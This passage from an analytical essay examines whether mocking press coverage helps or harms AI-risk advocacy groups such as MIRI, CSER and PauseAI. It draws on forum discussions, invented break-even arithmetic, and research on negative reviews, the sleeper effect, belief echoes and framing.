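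In its report on 2025, ControlAI states that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and that more than 110 have done so. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who don't, but this is still far better than MIRI expected from its pamphlets. It doesn't show that mockery would work, because these lawmakers heard a serious explanation from somebody who wanted to persuade them. ControlAI also reports that each supporter makes the next one slightly easier to persuade, and that in Canada, Germany and the United States it could begin by mentioning the dozens of British lawmakers who already supported it. That advantage comes from respectability as well as awareness, and ridicule could take it away.

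The ladder has a similar weakness. The commenter was there to guide each conversation from the Terminator to something more sensible, but a newspaper reader has no such guide and may stop at the joke. Researchers could test how often that happens by asking people who have read a mocking story whether they want to read a serious one, and comparing their answers with those of people who have read neither.

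### Whether repetition brings respect

In early April 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum urged people worried about AI to seek as much press coverage as they could. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, had just published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and journalists were suddenly interested. The post argued that the more people hear about the danger, the more seriously they will take it, even when a story tries to debunk it. It cited the illusory truth effect, which is the tendency to judge a statement more likely to be true if one has encountered it before.

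This effect applies to whichever statement people hear repeated. A story that repeats the claim "AI could kill everyone" may make that claim feel more plausible, even if the journalist rejects it. If the story instead repeats "these people are afraid of an imaginary torturer", that claim may feel more plausible. Something like this happened to LessWrong. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki presented the basilisk as an argument for giving money to AI research, without citing anyone who had used it that way, and other sites repeated the claim.

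A joke can also become familiar without its subject gaining respect. In 2018 the basilisk reached the celebrity pages because Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had bonded over a pun on it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained the decision theory behind the basilisk. Its readers learned about a curious puzzle but had no particular reason to worry more about AI.

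The 2023 post's author had moved from scepticism to concern after hearing respectable people give reasons for their worry, which is evidence for serious coverage. The post predicted that fewer than a quarter of stories would be antagonistic, and that fewer than a quarter of readers would react badly to the rest. On those guesses, more than half of all encounters would involve a fair story and a receptive reader, and someone whose first story treated the danger as a joke would soon meet several that took it seriously. It also advised against approaching reporters who had treated the subject as a joke. The post's argument therefore supports tolerating some mockery when most coverage is serious. It was reasonable to hope for mostly serious coverage in April 2023, but it would not have been in 2012.

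Researchers can measure part of this. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a study in which participants rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item. To test the claim about debunking with the same method, researchers would need to show participants mocking items as well as serious ones, repeatedly over several weeks, and ask separately about the danger and the people who warn of it.

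### Attention while it lasts

The 2023 post also urged campaigners to accept almost every invitation while journalists were interested, because, it said, even the biggest news stories last a median of seven days. Its model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who became a national figure during the 2020 Democratic primary partly by appearing on any programme that would have him. The post advised campaigners to worry less about technical precision, because a newcomer would probably remember little beyond the claim that AI could kill everyone.

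Interest did fade after the early excitement over ChatGPT. About two years later, Noah Wilson wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that extinction risk had mostly dropped out of major media. In his pilot study, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute explainer, so even brief coverage may be worth having, at least when it is serious. The warnings of September 2026 then brought the subject back. The scarcity of coverage is the easiest of these premises to check, since anyone can count stories, but a count can't establish whether the mocking ones helped.

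MIRI also began seeking public attention again, after cutting back its media work by 2014. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) described moving into policy and communications in 2023, and credited ChatGPT and other developments with making governments and the public more willing to discuss extinction. According to its communications strategy, the halt it now wants depends on convincing major powers. That requires far more supporters than a technical research programme does.

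PauseAI depends even more on press interest. Its *Theory of Change* notes that even small protests can get very good coverage because the subject is new. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in London, and PauseAI UK listed MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march. That is a lot of coverage for so few people, though it should decline as such protests become familiar.

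Attention can also fix a label on a group before it has had time to explain itself. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* warns that blockading an AI company's office over extinction will persuade no passer-by and "will just make you look like a doomsayer caricature". PauseAI's leaders share some of this concern. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes want media coverage to bring the danger and the idea of a pause into the mainstream. They use protests to show politicians how many people care, but fear that a group that comes across as rebels would lose credibility and make it harder for ordinary citizens to join. They are not defending mockery, and they would be more selective about attention than the 2023 post is.

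A commenter under that post warned that people who hear that AI is both powerful and dangerous may act only on the first part, a problem that applies even to respectful coverage. Another commenter pointed out that people worried about unsafe AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then built it. The post's author replied that the message was simple enough to survive, and that a journalist's question about extinction at a White House briefing showed how much the audience had changed. But the founders had understood and believed the message, and drew a different conclusion from it than PauseAI did, so even coverage that convinces people of the danger may not lead them to support a halt.

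## The case for choosing which coverage to seek

An organisation can choose its journalists, outlets and wording instead of avoiding the press altogether or welcoming every article. It can also accept some distortion when the rest of a story is sound. LessWrong members discussed how to do this in the 2014 thread *Article in the Guardian about CSER*, where a commenter suggested that "shoddy publicity pointing in the right direction" might be worth having.

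The Guardian published its article on 30 August 2014, a few weeks before CSER was due to start work properly. It was based on interviews with Rees, Price, Tallinn and the economist Partha Dasgupta. The headline called them "The scientific A-Team" and listed "the paperclip apocalypse" among the dangers they would protect against. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped with the piece, asked on LessWrong whether it would do more good or harm.

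### What the Guardian changed

By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the reporter was conscientious and asked for background reading, but knew much less about technology than the science writers CSER and FHI were used to. The newspaper also wanted some catastrophic scenarios, and Ó hÉigeartaigh sent a cautious text. He wrote that scientists opposed using geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) without in-depth study, but that pressure to use it might grow as climate change got worse. He asked the reporter to make clear that the scenarios were worst cases that deserved study, and that each might have only a 1% chance of happening. He explained that airline passengers wouldn't accept a 1% chance of a crash, and compared his job to an airline safety analyst's.

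The published version was more sensational and left out many of these qualifications. It kept the basic claims, including the warning that somebody could make a virus more infectious and release it.

He was more troubled that the Guardian printed the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's machine that takes people apart to make paperclips, as if it were a literal fear. Researchers use it as a toy example, with a deliberately trivial goal, to show that a harmless-looking instruction can have disastrous results. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not included it in his text. He had mentioned it in conversation, after struggling to explain why people couldn't simply outsmart something smarter than themselves. He thought the printed example looked "very silly in there, possibly deliberately so".

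Most people in the thread liked the article better than Ó hÉigeartaigh did. One called it by far the most positive and least sensational coverage they had seen from a writer outside the field, and said the previous two articles they had read were "about 30% Terminator references". Another thought it was the first to make the work itself sound prestigious. Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked a couple of friends who were new to the subject, and they thought better of it than he had expected. That is a tiny sample, but his friends could judge the article as ordinary readers would, while he was comparing it with the text he had sent and noticed the missing qualifications.

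One commenter doubted that the qualifications mattered much. The commenter argued that simplifying is an editor's job, that the average reader would otherwise have relied on a friend's remark or a horoscope rather than a scientific paper, and that many readers would forget the qualifications even if the newspaper printed them. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted the need to simplify, but worried about cases in which "we need to learn more, and should be careful meanwhile" becomes "scientists say don't do this". If readers do forget qualifications, arguing with editors over them is mostly wasted effort. Keeping out a vivid and silly example would still be worthwhile, because readers are likely to remember it.

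### Ways of choosing

FHI had spent a couple of years building a list of "safe hands" journalists. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that its publicity had become better and more consistent as a result. Such a list works best for reporters whom somebody already knows. For unfamiliar reporters, a commenter suggested reading their earlier articles and asking people they had interviewed. A rule in the same thread for borderline cases was to turn down writers who have already decided what they will say and accept those who make a real effort to understand, even if they do it badly.

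The Guardian's reporter passed that test, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had trusted the newspaper because of good earlier dealings with it. He later concluded that the reporter was hostile to technology in general and worried about social media ruining society, while the people being interviewed worried about catastrophe. CSER was therefore considering a stricter policy of accepting only opportunities that let its staff write the piece or edit it before publication. A commenter with almost ten years in public relations advised answering serious articles with one's own blog posts and videos. Ó hÉigeartaigh was inclined to do nothing about the Guardian article and let it "quietly slip away".

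The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism movement, developed the strict approach into a general theory in 2017. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* ranks ways of communicating by how much of an idea's detail they preserve. Long conversations and conferences rank high because people can cover many ideas in depth and correct misunderstandings, while political arguments on Twitter rank very low. Its main example of lost detail is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. The philosophers behind the idea had written about when it makes sense and for whom, but newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

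CEA combined this with a model by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, which separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. If publicity makes people more aware of an idea but no more favourable to it, a movement may gain some supporters now and lose more people who would have joined later. CEA's *Models of Community Building* concludes that movements should favour personal contact and detailed research over the mass media. The conclusion follows if most people would like the ideas once they understood them, and if a bad first impression lasts. CEA offered anecdotes for this, but no measurements.

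### MIRI's changes of policy

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that MIRI had been sensible to cut back its media work. MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives reasons that have little to do with mockery. The institute had sold its public conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and had found little benefit in presenting its case directly to general audiences. Staff had spoken to groups of about 15 to 50 people at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere, but only the talks at a conference for effective altruists had produced specific evidence of new help, in the form of donations. MIRI had also invited several major journalists to two events, but no major story resulted. MIRI blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believed and what it wanted to tell them. Even an accurate newspaper article has room for only a few of those steps.

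The public's response in 2023 changed MIRI's view. That March, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest AI systems. MIRI reports that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and that the public reacted more reasonably than MIRI had expected. According to Howe, in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, journalists and broadcasters wanted more interviews that year than MIRI could give.

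In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI describes being told to be more diplomatic, build up its credibility and avoid risking it by being weird. MIRI rejected this advice, which is close to what Wildeford had recommended ten years earlier, for three reasons. Many other groups were already taking the diplomatic approach, some of them with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, so hardly anybody was making the blunt case in public. MIRI also believed that audiences could tell when they were being manipulated. Most importantly, it thought governments would never agree to something as drastic as a worldwide halt without hearing the full argument for it. It accepted that people might dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while.

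The last reason depends heavily on what a group asks for. Officials who have never thought about extinction could be won over by a campaign for safety reports, but probably not by one to stop the whole field.

MIRI was still selective about how it reached people. It planned to attract attention through interviews and social media, and to inform anyone who looked MIRI up through a new website and a book. LessWrong had no such material for curious readers who looked up the basilisk. MIRI also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, and left protests to other groups.

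*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, let Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument at full length in their own words, although journalists' reactions were often polarised. MIRI (2025) wrote that the "end goal is not media coverage" but a public that understands the situation and responds adequately. It had the impression that people were more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted, so for 2026 it planned to produce less new material and help others raise the alarm with their own audiences. In a job advertisement that December, MIRI aimed to reach "as many eyes as possible". One job was to build a network of sympathetic journalists and video makers, and another was to find out which explanations worked.

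By June 2026 MIRI also had its own news channel, AI StopWatch, which publishes daily commentary on jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will become more willing to hear its view of the long-term danger. The public relations worker in the Guardian thread had recommended something similar twelve years earlier.

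In a footnote to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, a staff member disagreed with the change and argued for concentrating on technical evidence for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories, instead of philosophical arguments for the public.

### A break-even example

Whether a mocking article helps an organisation depends on which readers the organisation needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500,000 people read the article and 25 of them become active supporters. Another 200 readers are AI researchers, and 40 of them become less willing to listen. If gaining a supporter does *s* good and losing a researcher does *c* harm, the article's net effect is 25*s* − 40*c*. The article helps only if losing a researcher does less than 62.5% as much harm as gaining a supporter does good.

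| Invented case | New supporters | Researchers put off | Article helps if one lost researcher costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | 40 | 0.625 supporters |
| Few of the curious are suitable | 5 | 40 | 0.125 supporters |
| Hardly any researchers read it | 25 | 4 | 6.25 supporters |
| It also puts off 50 future supporters | 25 | 40 | It never helps |

In the last case, 500 of the other readers would have become supporters after hearing a serious version later, and the article puts off a tenth of them. The article then does harm even if researchers' support counts for nothing. This is the situation that multifoliaterose and CEA feared. People who welcome almost any attention assume either something like the third case or that a researcher's support is worth little more than anyone else's.

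The example also shows how MIRI could change its policy without changing its view of readers. In 2013 it needed a few exceptional mathematicians, and might have given up ten ordinary supporters to gain one. At that ratio, even the article in the third case does harm. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI states that it does not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and does not think it has to. Losing a researcher therefore matters less to it than before, but still matters because officials ask experts for advice.

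Being selective works best when articles differ a lot. Suppose that losing one researcher cancels out the gain of two supporters. The article in the starting case then has a net effect of 25 − 80, or −55. A fairer article that also wins 25 supporters but puts off only four researchers has a net effect of 25 − 8, or +17. An organisation ends up at −38 if it accepts both, at zero if it refuses both, and at +17 if it can tell them apart in advance and accepts only the fairer one.

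These sums leave out nearly all of the 500,000 readers. Most will never join anything, but they vote and answer pollsters. A very small change in their belief or in their support for regulation could matter more than the 25 supporters and 40 researchers combined.

### What choosing cannot control

Organisations can choose who interviews them but not what headline the story gets, and writing the article themselves may not prevent a dismissive one. In 2012 the Guardian put its Terminator reference above a piece by Rees. Refusing an interview is also risky, because the journalist may write the story anyway and rely on critics.

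Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, gives the example of a Blackpool hotel that housed people working on effective altruism projects. The residents turned away a journalist from The Economist at the door, and he wrote his article anyway. He reported that none of them was keen to talk, and ended by quoting a neighbouring hotelier who called them "noisy fuckers". Arepo suspects that these details took the place of a proper look at their work. A friend who had advised against the visit later disputed parts of the story, and did not know whether letting the journalist in would have led to more mockery or less.

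The replies to Arepo include strong support for refusing. One commenter, Habryka, called most journalists "traps" and said that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it, though he acknowledged that he had probably heard more about the bad cases. Another, who had been on a radio programme in 2018, thought the result was fair to positive. A third remembered a survey of people whom journalists had written about, in which roughly 20% found the coverage accurate, 60% found minor errors and 20% called it seriously false. That commenter couldn't find the survey again, and it wasn't about effective altruists.

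Regretting an interview doesn't show that refusing would have been better. Suppose the mocking article in the invented example would appear anyway, but would put off 60 researchers instead of 40 without an interview. Refusing would then lower its net effect from −55 to −95, so the interview was worth giving even though the article did harm. But refusing sometimes stops a story, and on these numbers it is better if it reduces the chance of publication below about 58%. A commenter suggested, half in jest, that organisations should flip a coin for each interview request and record whether an article appeared and how accurate it was. That would supply the missing figures, but only after many interviews.

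A selective organisation may also be tempted to soften its claims to get better coverage. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that this misleads people and makes them suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He reasoned that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians were understandably treating proposals to regulate AI as attempts to protect established companies.

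Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations. His better evidence comes from requests for endorsements of the book. Of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. This suggests that bluntness doesn't repel all serious people, but those who replied were judging the whole book, not a mocking summary of it. Most people who worked in AI, the readers multifoliaterose worried about most, declined to comment. Soares also limits his advice to content. He accepts that arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash, so his argument doesn't defend the boasting that multifoliaterose criticised.

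A commenter on the 2024 strategy update pointed out another risk of bluntness. If MIRI stakes its reputation on the claim that making AI safe is extremely difficult, and researchers then appear to make progress, people may stop believing its other warnings. Others replied that MIRI should say what it thinks, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

Researchers can study what the numbers in the example represent. The number of people who look further weeks later depends on whether they remember the organisation's name or only the joke. The number of researchers who stop listening depends on whether contempt for a group spreads to its cause. The effect of coverage may also depend on whether a paperclip or a robot in the headline changes what readers believe about the danger, and whether experts and officials react differently from everyone else.

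## Whether people forget the mockery and remember the name

The LessWrong reader who welcomed Slate's article in 2014 was counting on people to forget the contempt before they forgot the name. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from sales of novels.

### Bad reviews in The New York Times

A bad review lowers people's opinion of a book, but it also tells some of them that the book exists. Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, argue that the balance between these effects depends on how many people had already heard of the book. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of book buyers know of a new novelist and 10% of those buy the novel, so 0.1% of the market buys it. A bad review triples the number who know of it but cuts the share of them who buy it to 6%, so sales rise to 0.18% of the market. If 80% of buyers already know about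 John Grisham's new thriller, a bad review might raise that to 81%, and the same fall from 10% to 6% would cut sales from 8% of the market to just under 5%.

To test the idea, Berger and colleagues took weekly American sales figures for 244 hardcover novels published between 2001 and 2003 that received a full-length review in The New York Times. They picked out the sentences in each review that seemed to express an opinion, shuffled them, and scored each one as positive, negative or neutral. A review counted as negative if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were favourable. They then compared each novel's sales after its review with their previous trend, over a window of up to nine weeks. They didn't compare these novels with unreviewed ones, because the newspaper may choose books that would have sold well anyway.

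The outcome in their model is the logarithm of the ratio of one week's sales to the previous week's, so a coefficient of *b* means that the review multiplied sales by e^*b*. The table converts the coefficients into percentages and gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Author's earlier books | After a positive review | After a negative review |
|---|---|---|
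| None or one | +41% (+16% to +73%) | +45% (−2% to +116%) |
| Two to nine | +32% (+10% to +59%) | +15% (−17% to +58%) |
| Ten or more | +52% (+7% to +116%) | −13% (−29% to +5%) |

The paper is best known for the 45% gain it found for little-known authors. The most striking example is *Fierce People* by Dirk Wittenborn, whose sales more than quadrupled after a reviewer complained that the characters had no personalities. But the average gain is significant only at the 10% level, and the margin of error includes a small loss. The fall for established authors, which Berger and colleagues give as 15%, rests on 23 books and isn't significant even at the 10% level. The difference between the two groups is significant at the 5% level. So the sales evidence that bad reviews help unknown writers is weaker than the evidence that they harm unknown writers less than famous ones.

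The reviews probably caused the jumps in sales. Berger and colleagues had sales by city for 33 of the books, and the jump was larger around New York, where more people read the Times.

It is less clear that awareness was the reason. A review in the Times is a distinction, so a reader may ignore the criticism and conclude that the book is worth noticing. Berger and colleagues reject this explanation because it implies that bad reviews should have helped established authors too. That reply isn't conclusive, since readers already consider an established author like Grisham worth noticing. Similarly, a long profile in Harper's, even an unkind one, may give a small institute some of the same distinction, but a passing joke probably doesn't.

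### Two experiments with an invented thriller

Berger and colleagues then tested whether people forget what a reviewer thought. They gave 252 participants a favourable or unfavourable review of either Grisham's forthcoming *The Appeal* or *The Report*, a novel that didn't exist. The wording was the same for both books. Participants rated how likely they were to buy the book, from 1 to 7, either straight away or after a long series of unrelated tasks.

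The unfavourable review put people off Grisham's novel whether they answered straight away or after a delay. It put them off *The Report* only when they answered straight away. After the delay, people were about equally interested in *The Report* whichever review they had read, and those who had read the unfavourable one were more interested than those who had answered immediately. This is what the forgetting argument predicts. People have few associations with an unknown name to connect a criticism to, so they forget the criticism more easily.

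But the delay fell within a single session, so the experiment covers minutes rather than the weeks that matter to an organisation. The bad review was also gentle. Readers in a pretest rated it −0.68 on a scale from −3 to 3, and it praised the strength of the themes while complaining of "cloying prose". Berger and colleagues expect that really harsh publicity would turn most people away.

This experiment had no group that read nothing about the book, so it couldn't establish whether a bad review was better than no review. The next experiment could make that comparison. Berger and colleagues asked 137 people online to rate how aware they were of eight books by clicking on an unnumbered line, which the computer scored from 0 to 700. Each participant later read a good or bad review of one of the two thrillers, did more unrelated tasks, and rated all the books again.

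Awareness of *The Report* rose by 48 points among people who had read any review of it, and by 9 points among those who had read about Grisham instead. Opinions of *The Report* barely differed between the groups. Participants who had read the bad review were somewhat more likely to want to buy it than those who had read nothing about it, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). The same review reduced interest in Grisham's book.

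In a statistical analysis, increased awareness accounted for much of the extra interest in *The Report*. This fits the theory, but participants reported their buying intentions before rating their awareness a second time, so somebody who had just expressed interest in a book might have claimed to know it better.

The theory also predicts that mockery won't help even an obscure group if the people who read it already know the group exists. Negative customer reviews on Amazon reduce sales even of little-known books. Berger and colleagues point out that people who read those reviews have usually searched for the book, so they already know it exists. RationalWiki's page was similar in 2014. People who googled "Roko's basilisk" had already heard of it, so a hostile page could change their opinion of LessWrong but add little to their awareness. Slate could reach people who had never heard of the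 basilisk or LessWrong.

### How a distrusted message can gain force

Psychologists have studied forgetting over longer periods through the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time because people forget why they distrusted it. The reason for distrust, called a discounting cue, might be an untrustworthy source or a note that the message is false.

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's first explanation was that soldiers initially discounted the film because of its source, then forgot the source but remembered the content.

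Experiments in the early 1950s complicated this account. Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people the same texts under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources persuaded more people at first, but their advantage shrank over the following weeks, even though participants could still name the untrustworthy sources when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a source's influence can fade once people stop thinking of it when the topic comes up, even if they still remember it. By analogy, a subscriber might remember that Harper's had mocked MIRI but not think of it when a colleague mentions the danger of AI.

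Many attempts to reproduce the effect failed, and in the early 1970s some reviewers advised psychologists to give it up. In the 1980s, Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when people learned of a reason to distrust the source after reading its message. Information that comes last tends to fade faster, and people who already know that a source is unreliable may not bother to take in its arguments.

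Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured effects in standard deviations, written *d*. A *d* of 0.25 means the average person in one group scores higher than about 60% of the other group. The second measurement typically came two to three weeks after the message.

On average, people who had a reason to distrust the message moved towards it by 0.08, but so did people who had received no message, so there was no general sleeper effect in the strict sense. Over the same period, the effect of messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. Distrusted messages had a smaller effect at first, but it lasted better.

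The strict effect did appear, at about 0.25, when the discounting cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments, because the topic affected them, they knew something about it, or they had read the message more than once. Persuasion grew by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer, such as a note that the message was wrong, and by only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. Part of that gap is probably due to order, because the disclaimers always came after the message. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the cue, the effect was weaker where more people did.

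Kumkale and Albarracín also looked for cases where a discredited message left people less persuaded than no message at all, and found no sign of this overall. People who had read an argument along with a reason to distrust it agreed with it more than people who had read nothing, by 0.19 immediately and by about 0.30 later. This bears on the fear that contempt for Yudkowsky leaves people less receptive to his cause than if they had never heard of him.

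These messages differed from mocking articles, however. They averaged about 500 words and typically made five arguments, mostly to university students in a laboratory or classroom. A feature writer who finds a group ridiculous rarely gives its case that much room. The cue was usually information about who had written the text, which is much milder than portraying the writer as a cultist.

### Which way the sleeper effect cuts

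Whether forgetting helps a group depends on what readers take an article's message to be. If they take it to be the argument about AI, the mockery is a reason to distrust that argument, and the group gains as readers forget the mockery. But if readers conclude that the people making the argument are absurd, the mockery is the message, and they may forget reasons to doubt it.

An article could help through the sleeper effect if it first made a strong case for the danger and then mocked the people warning of it. The press generally puts the mockery first. The BBC's readers in 2012 saw the Terminator before they reached Price's argument, and Harper's put "apocalyptic libertarians" in its subtitle, before Frank had explained anything. Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion didn't grow over time (−0.02) when people learned that the source was untrustworthy before they received the message.

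The sales-pitch articles of autumn 2026 fit the conditions for the sleeper effect better. Coxon and the heads of the AI companies issued their warnings in September, and Serazio's reason for distrusting them came a month later. Many readers also had reason to think about the subject because AI was already affecting their work. Under the sleeper effect, suspicion of the companies' motives would fade faster than the warning.

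Reminding people of a distrusted source can stop its message from becoming more persuasive over time. In a 1953 experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of such a source just before asking for their opinion again. Persuasion fell by 0.21 in that group and rose by 0.11 among people who received no reminder, although neither change was clearly different from zero. Newspaper readers get a similar reminder whenever a story about extinction quotes the head of a company that sells AI. A warning from MIRI or a university scientist doesn't remind them of a financial interest in the same way.

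The same mechanism works against a group when readers first distrust whoever is mocking it. Someone who found RationalWiki's page in 2014 might have dismissed it as anonymous and hostile. Months later they might remember that LessWrong had something to do with a torturing AI but no longer connect that memory with the page. Respectable outlets pose a related risk. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a sleeper effect in which weak messages from a credible source become more persuasive over time. If that applies to journalism, a weak argument against a group could grow more convincing because it appeared in a good newspaper.

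Replying to an article may help only temporarily. A rebuttal works as a disclaimer that comes after the message, and Kumkale and Albarracín found the sleeper effect most readily when the disclaimer came in that order. Readers may accept the rebuttal on the day, then forget it and remember the original story. This is a reason for caution about the advice in the 2014 thread on the Guardian article to answer serious articles with blog posts and videos. Such a reply still helps people who read it before they have formed an opinion, but a group can't assume that one reply will be enough.

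### Impressions that outlast a correction

Political scientists have found that a false story can lower people's opinion of someone even after they accept that it is false. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) named this effect and found it in three experiments on negative political claims, even when she corrected the claims immediately.

Her doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), distinguishes two ways a false accusation can keep affecting opinion after it has been corrected. Sometimes the accusation makes a stronger emotional impression than the correction. At other times people reason that a politician who attracts one false accusation is more likely to be guilty of something else. A reader who learns that LessWrong's members never believed in the basilisk could likewise decide that members of a forum with that reputation must hold other strange opinions.

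Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, measured how long a refuted accusation affects people's opinion of someone they know almost nothing about. Participants read a short biography and two mock social media posts for each of a large set of invented candidates. For some candidates, the first post accused them of misconduct and the second refuted the accusation with facts. For others, both posts were harmless. The refuted accusations lowered ratings by about half a standard deviation at first, and by 0.27 standard deviations after roughly half an hour. In the second experiment, about 400 people came back two days later, and the effect was still 0.27.

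Forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain this result. Participants recognised accusations better than refutations after a delay, but accusations still lowered ratings when Cohen and colleagues looked only at cases where participants correctly remembered which posts they had read.

This appears to contradict Berger and colleagues, who found that criticism of an unknown thriller lost its effect within one session. Both teams studied unknown targets, so the difference may instead be due to severity, because misconduct is evidence of bad character and dull prose is only a minor fault. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) propose along similar lines that people spontaneously infer a person's character from a false claim about them, and that correcting the claim need not remove the inference.

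If that is right, some of the ways journalists portray AI-risk groups should leave longer-lasting impressions than others. A picture of the Terminator makes an idea look far-fetched but implies little about anyone's character, so the impression might fade as the bad review did. Calling a group a cult is closer to an accusation. Readers could forget the Bible-study comparison, the reporter's name and the newspaper, and still feel that something was wrong with the group.

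The evidence for lasting damage is mixed, though. Cohen and colleagues cite two sets of studies in which a retraction completely cancelled the effect of a false accusation against an invented person, and in some cases people even overcorrected. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023), a much larger project that Thorson co-authored, reports eight studies with 17,681 people during the last two months of the 2020 American election. Each participant read real examples of misinformation, fact-checks of them, or neither. The false stories raised belief in the false claim by 4.3 points out of 100, and the fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5. But neither moved people's feelings about the real politicians and groups involved by as much as a quarter of a point.

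By late 2020 most Americans had already formed opinions of the people in those stories, so one more allegation could change little. Cohen's invented candidates are probably a better comparison for organisations like MIRI in 2014 or PauseAI in 2026, about which few Americans had formed an opinion. Elon Musk and Sam Altman are more like the politicians, and a mocking article about either is unlikely to change how many readers feel about him.

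Corrections also wear off. Coppock and colleagues still detected 66% of the fact-checks' initial effect on belief after a week, and 50% after more than two weeks. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, found that people revise their beliefs very well at first but rarely maintain the change. In a British experiment on a 2017 campaign claim about immigration and the National Health Service, the effect of a fact check had disappeared by the follow-up survey, and it made little difference whether an independent body or a partisan newspaper had issued it.

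After reading an article that debunks the claim that AI could kill everyone, readers might gradually return to what they believed before. That would help campaigners only with readers who were already worried, since those who had never considered the idea would go back to not considering it.

All these experiments concern claims that somebody later corrected. Most mockery of AI-risk groups needs no correction, because it consists of selected facts and opinions. The detail about the man's socks and sandals, for example, was presumably accurate. Nothing prompts readers to discard such details, so they will probably remember them at least as well as claims they know to be false.

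Anecdotes may also last better than statistics. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) compared false numbers with false stories in online experiments that paid participants for accurate beliefs. After participants learned that the information was false, the numbers had little or no effect on their beliefs, but the stories still had a substantial effect. A community responding to an article might therefore do better to tell its own story than to cite its own survey results, as some LessWrong members proposed after the Harper's article.

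### How long a frame lasts

A mocking article may also affect how readers interpret later news, even if they remember nothing specific about the group. *How long do news framing effects last?* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2016) reviews experiments that measured people's opinions again some time after they had read a story with a particular frame. Most found effects that outlasted the first reading, but how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people had also seen a competing frame.

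One Amsterdam experiment measured opinions again after one day, one week and two weeks, and the effect of the frame faded surprisingly little. It lasted longest among people with a moderate knowledge of politics, who may know enough to absorb a frame but not enough to counter it. Many newspaper readers are in a similar position on AI.

The role of competing frames suggests that dismissive stories did more lasting harm in 2012 than they do now. Someone who read that Cambridge was preparing for a robot uprising probably read nothing else about CSER that year. Someone who read Ball or Serazio in the autumn of 2026 had very likely seen a serious warning in the previous month. A competing story may not change readers' minds, but it gives them another way to interpret the next piece of news.

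Lecheler and Keer, two communication researchers at Amsterdam, note the criticism that one-shot experiments neglect how framing accumulates. According to *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), a review of research in the leading communication journals, studies that follow people over time are fairly common, but few set out to examine long-term influence. Researchers therefore have a rough idea of how one slanted story affects people over two weeks, but know much less about the effect of seeing Terminator pictures for a decade.

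Repetition could remind readers of a joke they would otherwise forget. In seven experiments with 3,679 adults, psychologists placed a hostile counter-message inside a close copy of a rival's misleading advertising. When people saw the original again, it reminded them of the counter-message, and the damage to the rival lasted. References to The Terminator may have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. Once readers associate AI risk with the film, a serious warning can remind them of it. The people who see the most coverage would then be the least likely to forget the mockery.

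### From novels to warnings

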